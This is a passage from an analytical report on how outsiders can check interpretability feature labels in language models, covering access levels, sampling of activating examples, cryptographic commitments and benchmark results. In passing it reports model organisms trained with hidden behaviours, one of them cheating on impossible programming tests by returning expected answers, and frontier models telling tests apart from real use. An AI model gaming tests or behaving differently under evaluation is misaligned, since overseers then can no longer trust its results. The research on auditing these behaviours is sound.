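The 6.5% figure comes from counting internal states that Anthropic's tools described as awareness of a test. Outsiders can't check those descriptions, and the states may partly reflect how artificial a prompt looks, an objection Šekrst and Geld raised about a similar measure. So part of the case for looking inside models rests on labels that outsiders have to take on trust. This doesn't refute Apollo's argument, because doubts about a measurement are a good reason to let someone else repeat it.

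Apollo isn't a neutral party either. It evaluates unreleased models for the leading developers, and it worked with Casper and colleagues on the 2024 paper. But O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, credits OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Apollo with showing that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability.

### How the argument applies to feature labels

If a developer swapped the labels of a model's "guilt" and "cooking" features, the model would give the same answers as before, so no set of queries could reveal the swap. In Cen and Alur's notation, f covers only inputs and outputs, so a label's precision and recall are not properties of f. Their framework can still handle a label, but only if the auditor has evidence besides queries.

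This makes the argument against black-box audits stronger for labels than for audits in general. Queries will reveal some, but not all, of a model's dangerous behaviour, whereas they reveal nothing about a label's precision or recall, even if the model never detects that it is being tested and its explanations of its behaviour are always accurate.

The argument is a weaker case for *full* access, though, because grey-box access can already include some activations. More recent frameworks distinguish more clearly between reading a model's internals and changing them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes observing neuron activations as grey-box access and changing internal states as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert,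 2026), a report that Google supported, also separates "read" from "write" access. Tests of precision and recall need only read access, while steering needs write access.

The distinction could matter for regulation, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access matches what the code calls "best practice", grey-box access matches "the state of the art", and white-box access matches "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a developer that let evaluators read a feature's activations would offer the middle level of access, and one that let them steer freely would offer the highest.

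The security risks differ too. Charnock and colleagues warn that even output probabilities can reveal details such as a model's internal dimensions, and that activations and gradients could help someone recover parts of the model. Disclosing how strongly one named feature fires on a text reveals much less than disclosing the full list of activations. This step beyond queries is easy to justify to developers, because without it nobody outside the company can test the developer's claim about the feature.

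Some problems with black-box audits remain at any level of access. Even an auditor with all of a model's weights can't run it on every text about guilt, so the measured recall of a guilt feature still depends on which texts the auditor picks. Test awareness could also affect the results. If the model represents invented stories of wrongdoing differently from real episodes, a feature's recall on the stories may not predict its recall in use very well.

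### Testing a causal claim with a steered model

Queries can test whether a feature affects a model's answers as its label suggests if the developer offers a version of the model with that feature steered. Anthropic briefly offered one in 2024, a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anyone can send the same prompts to the steered and ordinary models and compare the answers, without access to activations or weights.

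To test a safety claim, a checker would need one version of the model with the feature strengthened, one with it suppressed, and a control with an unrelated edit of the same size, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature showed. If the developer left its safety filters on, they might block the answers that the steering produced, making a dangerous feature look harmless. This is the earlier problem of not being able to study a system's parts separately.

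Even with all of these versions, the user would have to trust that the developer had changed the feature it named, because a hidden instruction to keep talking about bridges could produce similar answers. Someone with access to the developer's systems would have to confirm that the developer had made the advertised edit.

Outsiders would still need the developer's records to check where the label came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit partly as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. By that definition, an audit could cover both a label in a system card and the records behind it.

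### Access does not make the methods reliable

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires white-box and outside-the-box access, but that such access is not sufficient. They acknowledge that researchers often judge interpretability tools by intuition, and that these tools lag behind what auditors need. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that SAE features still fall far short of those needs.

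In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools were all black-box and had another AI write many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit overall, but they helped with some models that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with the features and 1 of 16 without. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government had led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with either of two prompt-writing tools, it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

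Relevant labels didn't always help either. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Some of these failures were therefore due to the investigator rather than the labels.

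The *Pando* experiments give a more direct reason for doubt. Zhong and colleagues gave the predicting AI a list of SAE features with automatically written labels. For models that had learned no explanation, its accuracy was 74.9% with the features and 75.0% without them. The better of two gradient methods raised it to 79.7%. The researchers then checked whether each tool's scores could separate the facts that a model's rule used from those it ignored. The gradient methods did this fairly well, but the SAE features did no better than chance. A feature that fires whenever a car's colour comes up may be correctly labelled "colour" even if colour doesn't affect the model's decision.

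Both benchmarks measure whether features help someone discover a hidden behaviour, not whether the labels are accurate. The *Pando* dictionary also predates the training that installed the rules, so it may have lacked the relevant features. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, raise the broader concern that training a model to have a hidden behaviour can damage it in other ways. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method and found that the originals had lost some of their general chat ability and reasoned noticeably less naturally. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens became for finding its rule. This tool shows which words a model favours partway through its layers. It doesn't use SAE features, so the result doesn't show that they would improve too, but it does mean that a tool's score on deliberately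 altered models may not carry over to ordinary ones.

Zhong and colleagues had the weights, the dictionary and the true rules, so they could show that the labelled features gave little information about their models' decisions. Outsiders have none of these for a closed model, so a developer can publish an equally uninformative label in a system card without anyone outside the company being able to tell. These findings are therefore not a reason to keep auditors out.

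## Released activating examples: the Claude 3 Sonnet features

The simplest way to let outsiders check a label is to publish text on which the feature fires, because they then don't need access to the model. Anthropic did this in May 2024 for its three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries (1M, 4M and 34M features). Outside readers soon used the published material to argue that one of the best-known labels was misleading.

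### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Every feature in Anthropic's online browser has a serial number, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so readers know which feature a label belongs to. The accompanying paper prints excerpts from the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues also divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into equal intervals and picked texts at random from each. Readers of the browser can therefore see some weak activations, which the Mythos Preview card does not show.

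Templeton and colleagues plot Claude 3 Opus's relevance scores against activation strength for four features with simple labels. Their scale has two grades between "irrelevant" and a clean match. The lower grade covers text that is only vaguely related to the label, or related somewhere away from the marked words, and the higher one covers text that is loosely related. So whether a firing on another San Francisco landmark fits the label "Golden Gate Bridge" depends on which grades the reader accepts as a fit.

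The steered model that Anthropic offered to the public was online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. In the paper's steering experiment, the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest observed activation. This is good evidence of what the feature does at extreme strengths, but it doesn't show what the feature does at the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

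Anthropic did not release the model's or the dictionaries' weights. The paper omits the model's size, leaves the units off some plots and shows text split by a simplified tokenizer (which divides text into tokens). The published examples came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. They included no conversations in the format Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, and Templeton and colleagues warn that they may not clearly show what features related to such conversations do.

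### The re-analysis on LessWrong

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. The post estimates by eye, from Anthropic's graph, that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature well only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of its firings. Anthropic's own model scored the median firing as irrelevant to the bridge.

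The figure is rough and concerns a single feature, but the pattern is common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and on the word "shuttle" in text unrelated to space.

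The LessWrong post warns that someone who monitored an AI by shutting it down whenever its "code error" feature fired would get too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

One commenter agreed that people shouldn't interpret a feature by its maximum activation, but said that strength still matters because removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength when calculating what share fits the label. Templeton and colleagues similarly expect very weak activations to mean little, and say that the largest ones have the most effect on behaviour.

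This is a fair reply to the 10% figure, but weak activations still aren't safe to ignore. The same commenter pointed out that a model could represent deception through weak activations of several features together. Activation strength is also an unreliable guide to effect across different features. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly a feature activated and how much removing it changed the output.

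The LessWrong author also asked whether a larger dictionary contains the same features as a smaller one. Anthropic had listed safety-relevant features from both the 1M and the 34M dictionaries. The author searched the 34M list for features related to each of the 22 in the 1M list, and found matches for only 7. For example, the author paired "Villainous plots to take over the world" with "Expressions of desire to seize power", but found no match for "Political revolution".

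Another commenter objected that Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive and gave 80% odds that a search of the full 34M dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Only Anthropic could run that search. The author accepted that the lists might be incomplete, but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the entries, since some formed neat pairs across the two dictionaries.

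The commenter's objection seems to rule out reading 7 out of 22 as a rate. The count also depends on how loosely one matches descriptions. The author found no match for "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks", although the 34M list includes "Contents of scam/spam emails". A broad feature may also split into several narrower ones with different labels. Templeton and colleagues report that one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to eleven in the 34M dictionary. Separately trained dictionaries do differ, but comparing selected labels can't show how much.

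### How the choice of examples changes the apparent precision

An invented feature shows how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose it fires on 1,000,000 tokens of a text collection. All of the strongest 1% fit the label, and so do 8% of the rest. That makes 10,000 + 79,200 = 89,200 fitting firings, so the label's precision is 8.9%. Readers could get very different impressions of it from genuine examples:

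| Examples shown | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| Equal numbers from ten strength intervals of equal width | about 91% |
| 200 from the strongest 1% and 200 from the rest, pooled | about 54% |
| 400 at random from all firings | about 9%, give or take 3 points |

The second row assumes that the strongest 1% of firings are spread over the upper nine intervals and the rest fall in the lowest. The label then looks perfect in every interval except the lowest, which contains 99% of the firings. Anthropic's browser also uses intervals of equal width, so the LessWrong author wanted it to show the share of firings in each.

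The margin in the last row comes from the usual formula for a proportion p in a random sample of n, with 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.089 × 0.911/400) ≈ 0.028

A sample of 400 firings gives about the same margin of error whether the feature fired a million times or a billion.

Weighting by strength, as the commenter proposed, would raise the figure, but not enough to support the label. If the strongest 1% of firings are on average 20 times as strong as the rest, and the weak firings that fit are no stronger than other weak ones, the weighted share is 279,200 out of 1,190,000, or 23%. Anyone who built a monitor on this feature would face the trade-off that worried the LessWrong author. If every firing set off an alarm, 91% of the alarms would be false. Limiting alarms to the strongest 1% would eliminate the false ones but miss 89% of the firings that fit.

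### Why activating examples cannot measure recall

Recall depends on how many tokens in the collection fit the label, which a list of firings doesn't show. The invented feature fires on 89,200 tokens that fit its label. If the collection contains 100,000 such tokens, recall is 89%, and if it contains 10 million, recall is below 1%. Even a complete list of the feature's 1,000,000 firings would look the same in both cases.

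Adding random text on which the feature did not fire won't help much in finding the cases it misses when the concept is rare. If the collection has a billion tokens and the feature misses 100,000 cases, with a recall of 47%, only about one in 10,000 inactive tokens is a missed case. A random sample of 1,000 inactive tokens has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so a feature that misses more than half of its concept would usually pass the check.

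*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports a case of this kind in a small open model. One feature fired on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest". A close reading of the same passages showed that it stayed inactive on several other uses of these words, both before and after the firings. The automatic scoring had compared firings with random inactive text, and the paper suggests that inactive examples closer in meaning to the active ones might have revealed these misses.

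Released examples can at least help someone write a recall test. In the method of Tian and colleagues, a language model needs only 15 activating excerpts per feature to write similar texts. In their experiments, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels were often too general. Anyone could generate new texts from Anthropic's published excerpts, but only Anthropic could run them through Claude 3 Sonnet and report which ones activated the feature.

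Such tests may matter more for large dictionaries. Tian and colleagues found that features missed more of the similar texts, on average, as dictionaries grew, although the largest they tested had 1 million features. The LessWrong author suggested an even simpler test of finding every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a collection and plotting how strongly the feature fires on each. A bad result would damage the case for the label, though a good one would not show that the feature also fires on indirect references to the bridge.

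### What a better release would contain

A better release would start with a random sample of firings at each level of strength, along with the number of firings at that level. The levels could each contain the same number of firings. Paulo and colleagues rank each feature's firings by strength, then score the feature on 10 examples from each tenth and 100 examples where it is inactive. An unweighted average over the 100 firings then estimates precision. For the invented feature, though, such a sample would include only about one firing from the strongest 1%, the ones a developer is most likely to cite.

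Taking 200 firings from the strongest 1% and 200 from the rest solves this problem if the developer publishes each group's share of all firings. Readers can then weight the two results by those shares (0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 8% = 8.9%) instead of pooling them, which would give 54%. The margin of error on the overall figure grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4, but if all 200 strong firings fit the label, readers can be 95% confident that at least 98.5% of all the strong ones do.

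Readers also need to know how often the feature fires overall. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that fires on more than 96% of all tokens. Readers could not learn this from a page of well-chosen climate texts, but they could see it from the firing rate. The paper also describes features that reach their listed maximum only on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. If the developer divides the range up to such a maximum into equal intervals, every ordinary firing could fall into the lowest few, so the developer should say how it treated special tokens.

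Each excerpt has to be long enough to include whatever made the feature fire. Tian and colleagues cut their excerpts to ten tokens on either side of where the feature fired and found that many features no longer fired on the shortened text. A reader who sees only a short snippet may reject a good label because the relevant sentence came before the snippet.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a usable design for including inactive text. It tests each label on up to 50 firings from across the four quarters of the activation range, 50 random texts on which the feature is inactive, and up to 50 near misses, which are inactive texts on which a feature with a similar direction fires. It uses separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens each, to write and test the labels.

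The near misses worth including depend on the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a grammatical pattern should still fire when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. For "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", useful near misses might include a jury's guilty verdict, a polite apology for a late reply and a character who is embarrassed but blameless. The release should also include confessions that never use the word "guilt", to check for cases the feature misses.

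Templeton and colleagues ran a small test of this type on their "code error" feature. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on a division by zero. A reader with only a list of the feature's firings could not have ruled out a general typo detector so directly.

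Many labels would probably fail a test that included inactive text. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had a language model name 11,082 features of an open Llama model, using clinical text. A second model then used each name alone to predict which held-out passages activated the feature. Shen kept a name if the correlation between the predictions and the real activations was at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only 1,772 names, or 16%, passed. The threshold is demanding and the text is specialised, so the rate for other models could be very different, but the result is a reason not to presume that an untested label is right.

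The release ends with a description of the text collection, including its sources, size and any filtering. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the labels of about 250 features at a time in two open models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For one common score, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in the smaller model. On three of the four scores tested, the ten best features on one draw were about as likely to be among the ten best on another as features picked at random. The scores also changed with the text collection. Some of that change is legitimate, since a feature may be specific to one kind of text, but the scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text. A developer should therefore publish results from several draws,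 and from the kind of text in which it claims the label matters.

### How to stop a developer from choosing the sample

Readers of such a release would still have to trust that the sample was random. Suppose 70% of a feature's firings fit its label, and the developer wants to publish a sample of 50 in which at least 80% fit. A single random sample has about an 8% chance of reaching 80%. If the developer privately draws 20 samples and publishes the best, the chance rises to about 81%, even though every published firing is genuine.

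Two standard tools from cryptography can prevent this. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives it too. The other is a source of public randomness that the developer can't predict or control, such as a lottery draw. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer fixes the label and the text collection, runs the model over the collection, and makes a numbered list of every firing with its text and strength.
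2. It publishes a hash of the list, the number of entries, a rule for turning random numbers into entry numbers, and the date of a future lottery draw.
3. After the draw, anyone can apply the rule and work out which 400 entries the developer has to release.
4. The developer releases those entries, and readers check that they match the hash.

With an ordinary hash, the final check would require the whole list, but a Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove that an entry was on the list, the developer reveals the entry and the neighbouring hash at each step, or 20 hashes for a million entries. The developer should also add a secret random string to each entry before hashing and reveal the string only with that entry. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a particular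 short text was on the list could hash it and look for a match.

This procedure stops the developer from changing the list or choosing the entries after the draw. However, the developer could still have deleted unfavorable firings or altered their strengths before hashing the list. To detect this, someone with access to the real model and dictionary would have to run them on part of the collection and compare the results with the committed list. The developer could also commit to lists for 1,000 features and report only the ten that did best, so it must publish every commitment, including those for labels that fail.

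Checkers can bias the result too, by looking at the firings one after another and stopping when the running total supports their view. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical remedy for this to interpretability experiments. If the checker fixes the sample size n in advance, a margin of ε with an error probability of at most δ requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For a margin of 3 points and an error probability of 5%, that is 2,050 firings. It is more than the 400 above because this formula holds whatever the true precision is. A checker who wants to look after every firing and stop at any time needs a wider margin, which after n firings is

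b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)), where δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

The δ_n for all possible stopping points add up to δ, so the chance that the true value ever falls outside the margin is still at most 5%. Reaching a 3-point margin now takes nearly 13,000 firings. In Asiaee's experiments, a more elaborate version that takes advantage of low variation in the data reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

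Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of networks that read handwritten digits and on circuits in GPT-2 Small, an old open model. It seems no one has published an application to SAE labels yet. But the method requires only random draws from a stated population and a score between 0 and 1, and a judgement of whether a firing fits its label can serve as the score. A checker can also concentrate on suspicious cases, such as weak firings, as long as some draws still come from the whole population and the checker reweights the results.

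The two ideas would work well together. The lottery result could randomly order the whole committed list, and the developer would reveal entries one at a time until the answer was clear. If a developer claimed 80% precision for the invented feature, about ten firings would usually be enough to refute the claim.

### Private and hazardous text

Revealing fewer entries helps because some activating text is unsuitable for publication. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in 2024 by using public collections, but even those contain personal details, such as the usernames in some of the forum posts it printed. Templeton and colleagues also removed a real person's name from an error message that the steered model had invented.

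Public web text is a poor substitute for agent transcripts when a developer uses a feature's label to explain an agent's misconduct. A guilt feature might fit its label well in novels but badly in coding sessions. However, a random sample of real sessions would contain customers' messages and code, and would reveal more of them if the excerpts were long enough to show why the feature fired. The developer could instead sample sessions run by its own staff or by users who had agreed to publication, though these would be less typical. It could also remove names and other identifying details, but editing a text can change whether a feature fires on it, as the shortened excerpts showed. The developer would therefore have to run the model on the edited version and publish the new activation beside the old one.

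For some labels, the best examples are also the most dangerous to publish. Anthropic's lists include features for the steps in building a nuclear weapon and for modifying viruses to spread more easily. Excerpts from public web pages add little to what a search engine can find, although ranking them by relevance would save a malicious reader some work. Excerpts from a company's own tests of dangerous abilities could be much more harmful.

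Anthropic withheld some examples in 2024 because they were unpleasant. It kept its most offensive bias features out of the main text and did not link to the examples for a general harmful-content feature. By Anthropic's estimate, that feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" when Claude refused to explain how to make methamphetamine. So readers could not examine the examples behind a label that helps explain a refusal.

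If the sample is random and the developer says how many entries it has withheld, readers can still work out the highest and lowest possible precision of the label in the sample. Suppose the developer withholds 40 of 400 sampled firings, and 300 of the remaining 360 fit the label. Precision is then between 75%, if none of the withheld firings fit, and 85%, if all of them do. If the developer withholds 200 and 167 of the remaining 200 fit, the range is 42% to 92%.

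## Published dictionary weights: what open models show and closed models would reveal

Anyone who has both a model and its dictionary can see where a feature fires in any text they choose, without waiting for the developer to release samples. Several open models allow this, and outsiders have used them to learn how labels go wrong. A closed model's dictionary would be much less useful on its own, because outsiders would not have the model to run it on.

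### What outsiders can download

Training dictionaries takes a lot of computing power and storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that Google DeepMind's first large release of dictionaries took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. They released the dictionaries because few groups outside industry had the resources to make them, and they note that dictionaries for closed models are harder for others to build on.

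*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It covers four points in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionaries trained at each point, for a total of 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features. Google DeepMind followed with a second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for its newer Gemma 3 models.

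| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, part of 27B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All | All |
| Features per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Scale | Over 400 dictionaries, or 2,000 with variants | 256 dictionaries | Over 1 trillion dictionary weights |

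All of these dictionaries and the models are free to download. People who don't want to run anything can use Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels. On its *Gemma-3-27B* page, a visitor can open a feature by number, pick one at random or search the labels. The site also offers steering and bulk exports. Its labels are only a starting point for checking. Meng and colleagues found them so uneven that they had a language model filter them before using them as training data.

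Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists research that the first release made possible, including work on hallucination and on finding secret knowledge in a model. The second release also helps with a problem in the Mythos Preview card, where the dictionary came from a snapshot and not the final model. McDougall and colleagues made a chat-model version of every Gemma 3 dictionary by training the base model's dictionary further. An outsider can run the same text through both models and see whether a feature still fires on the same things.

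The people who make these tools are cautious about them. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of a dictionary or its features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### An early test of automatic labels

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older open model. A neuron is a single number in the model's activations, not a direction found by an SAE. OpenAI scored each label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues then drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023).

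To measure recall, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences, which they ran through GPT-2 XL. To measure precision, they found places in a large body of text where each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each firing fitted the label. (They use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round.) On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and 50% of their firings fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on one mention of Thursday and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

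OpenAI's scores did not predict which labels would do well in the new test. The correlation was −0.1, though all 300 labels had high scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method used five texts where the neuron fired strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is only a 0.5% chance that the five random texts include one that does and so exposes the mistake.

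Researchers tested the neurons' causal role by swapping activations between prompts. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had on "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should produce the answer 2001. Because single neurons rarely have much effect, the researchers swapped groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same concept, such as numbers or places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activity followed the concept had a far larger effect. So the model had neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

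These percentages shouldn't be applied to today's labels. Researchers adopted SAEs partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things, and the models that write labels have improved. But Huang and colleagues also describe vague wording, which has nothing to do with neurons. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". Before testing a label like "pizza and related food items", a checker has to decide whether it includes lasagne, and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" needs a similar decision.

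### Newer tests of SAE labels

A label's score means little without a baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on real language models with SAEs trained on models whose weights were random. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average label scores were similar in several settings. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into the same numbers, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "guilt" there too. This doesn't make the features of trained models meaningless, but a developer who reports a high score should also report the score that the same procedure gives on a randomised model.

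McCann studied labels that fit their own feature but fit others equally well. Ten features labelled "she" are all at a single site in one model, and so are nine labelled "he". The same concept recurring at successive layers therefore can't explain every shared label, though it could account for many of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns", where it would be harmless. The experts who wrote the labels often knew of differences that the labels left out. They noted, for example, that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra and another in scientific text.

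McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. For each feature, the checker finds eight neighbours, which are features that tend to fire on the same texts. For each neighbour, the checker collects pairs of texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and asks a judge model which text fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 50%, the same as guessing. With four pairs per neighbour, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score. McCann has not yet run it on a dictionary, but it would suit safety evidence well, since a developer usually cites only a few features. For the guilt feature, it could show whether the label separates guilt from embarrassment or fear of punishment.

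Some labels describe what makes a feature fire, and others describe what it contributes to the output, a distinction that Lamsiyah and colleagues draw. McCann's collection has both kinds: "plural nouns" describes text that the model reads, while "promotes plural verbs" describes an effect on what it writes. Labels based on activating text can miss a feature's effects on the output, as Meng and colleagues note, citing a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For example, "guilt" would be a reasonable input label for two features that both fire on confessions, even if one made an apology more likely and the other made a denial more likely. Steering can reveal some of a feature's output effects, and so can a list of them like the one for the guilt feature in the Mythos Preview card.

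Effects also depend on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in an experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B, the gain on a standard test was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. A developer that publishes a steering result for a single prompt may have picked a favourable one without knowing it.

One new test concerns the whole dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They then calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss (its average prediction error):

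R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

Here R(M) is the original model's loss, and R(h) is the loss with reconstructions that use only features seen in a first batch of text. The term ε is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, η is the share of new texts that need a feature outside that set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The dictionary passes if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing words uniformly at random.

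Dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed. But beating uniform guessing is a very low bar for a language model, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about individual features. A dictionary could pass this test even if every label were wrong. In Llama 3 8B, later layers were much easier to certify than earlier ones, so a pass at one layer is weak evidence that another would pass.

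### How far dictionaries disagree

SAE training starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a "seed". If features were fixed parts of the model, changing the seed should make little difference. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithfulSAE* by training pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest total similarity. They counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

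Pairs of dictionaries trained on The Pile shared 54% of their features for GPT-2 Small, 58% for Llama 3.2 1B, 39% for Gemma 2B, 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model. Unrelated directions would almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 in spaces this large, so the shared features are real matches.

Part of the disagreement may come from short training. Cho and colleagues used 100 to 150 million tokens per dictionary, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. The choice of text also matters. For Pythia 2.8B, another open model, the shared portion was 29% with text the model had generated and 13% with a collection of instructions and answers. These results don't justify assuming that the share of features that would vanish with a new seed is either 89% or zero in a well-trained dictionary for a frontier model. Outsiders can't measure that share for a closed model.

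A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be informative. The second dictionary may have split the same concept between several features, or found a direction that just missed the cutoff. If steering along the direction changes the model's behaviour, that effect is real whichever seed produced it. But the disagreement undermines the inference from "this dictionary has a guilt feature" to "the model has a guilt representation, and this is it". The absence of a feature is even weaker evidence, since another run might have found one.

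Developers could deal with much of this by training several dictionaries. For the emptied files in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic could report whether each dictionary had a close match for the guilt feature and whether the match also fired when the model considered its plan. If this held in all of five dictionaries, the claim would depend much less on one training run, although Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature that recurs may still have the wrong label. Outsiders can already make this comparison for some layers of Gemma 3, because McDougall and colleagues released repeat dictionaries trained with different seeds.

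### A dictionary without its model

If Anthropic published the full Mythos Preview dictionary but kept the model closed, outsiders couldn't use the encoder, because it needs the model's activations as input. They could write test sentences about guilt but couldn't find out which ones activated the guilt feature. They still couldn't test the label's precision and recall or the feature's causal role.

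Outsiders could not substitute an open model's activations for a closed model's, because the numbers that make them up differ in meaning and possibly in count. Meng and colleagues translated between models in the same family by training a simple adapter to convert activations from the 4B Gemma 3 model into those of a larger one. They then used the adapter to label the 4B model's features. The labels agreed with the existing ones in 33% of cases, compared with 38% for a labelling model built for the 4B model. But training the adapter required activations from both models on the same text, and outsiders lack the closed model's activations.

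They could compare directions with each other. This would reveal near-duplicates of the guilt feature, and if Anthropic published the labels too, readers could see whether the nearest features were about remorse or something unrelated. Readers could also better judge whether the cosine of 0.13 between the "unsafe and risky code" feature and the "hateful" direction is meaningful. It is about eight times the typical size for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions (1/√4,096, or about 0.016), but features aren't random directions, so other features are a better comparison. With the dictionary and the emotion directions, anyone could count how many other features were at least as close to "hateful", and if a third of them were, the similarity would mean very little.

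However, angles are an unreliable guide to meaning. Meng and colleagues show two features, labelled "accessing information or services" and "more information" by their method, that had a cosine of 0.002 and so were almost exactly at right angles. Another pair, "lessons learned" and "lessons", had a cosine of 0.090. The examples are hand-picked and the labels could be wrong, but a checker who looked only at angles would have missed any connection between the features.

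Publication would also prove that the dictionary existed by the date of publication. This matters because dictionaries vary between training runs. If a feature that supports the developer's account appears in 11% of runs, a developer who trains 20 dictionaries has about a 90% chance of finding it in at least one (1 − 0.89²⁰). Fixing the dictionary before studying an incident prevents this, unless the developer fixes 20 and mentions only one. It doesn't stop anyone from searching through the dictionary's millions of features, or from changing a label later unless the labels were fixed too.

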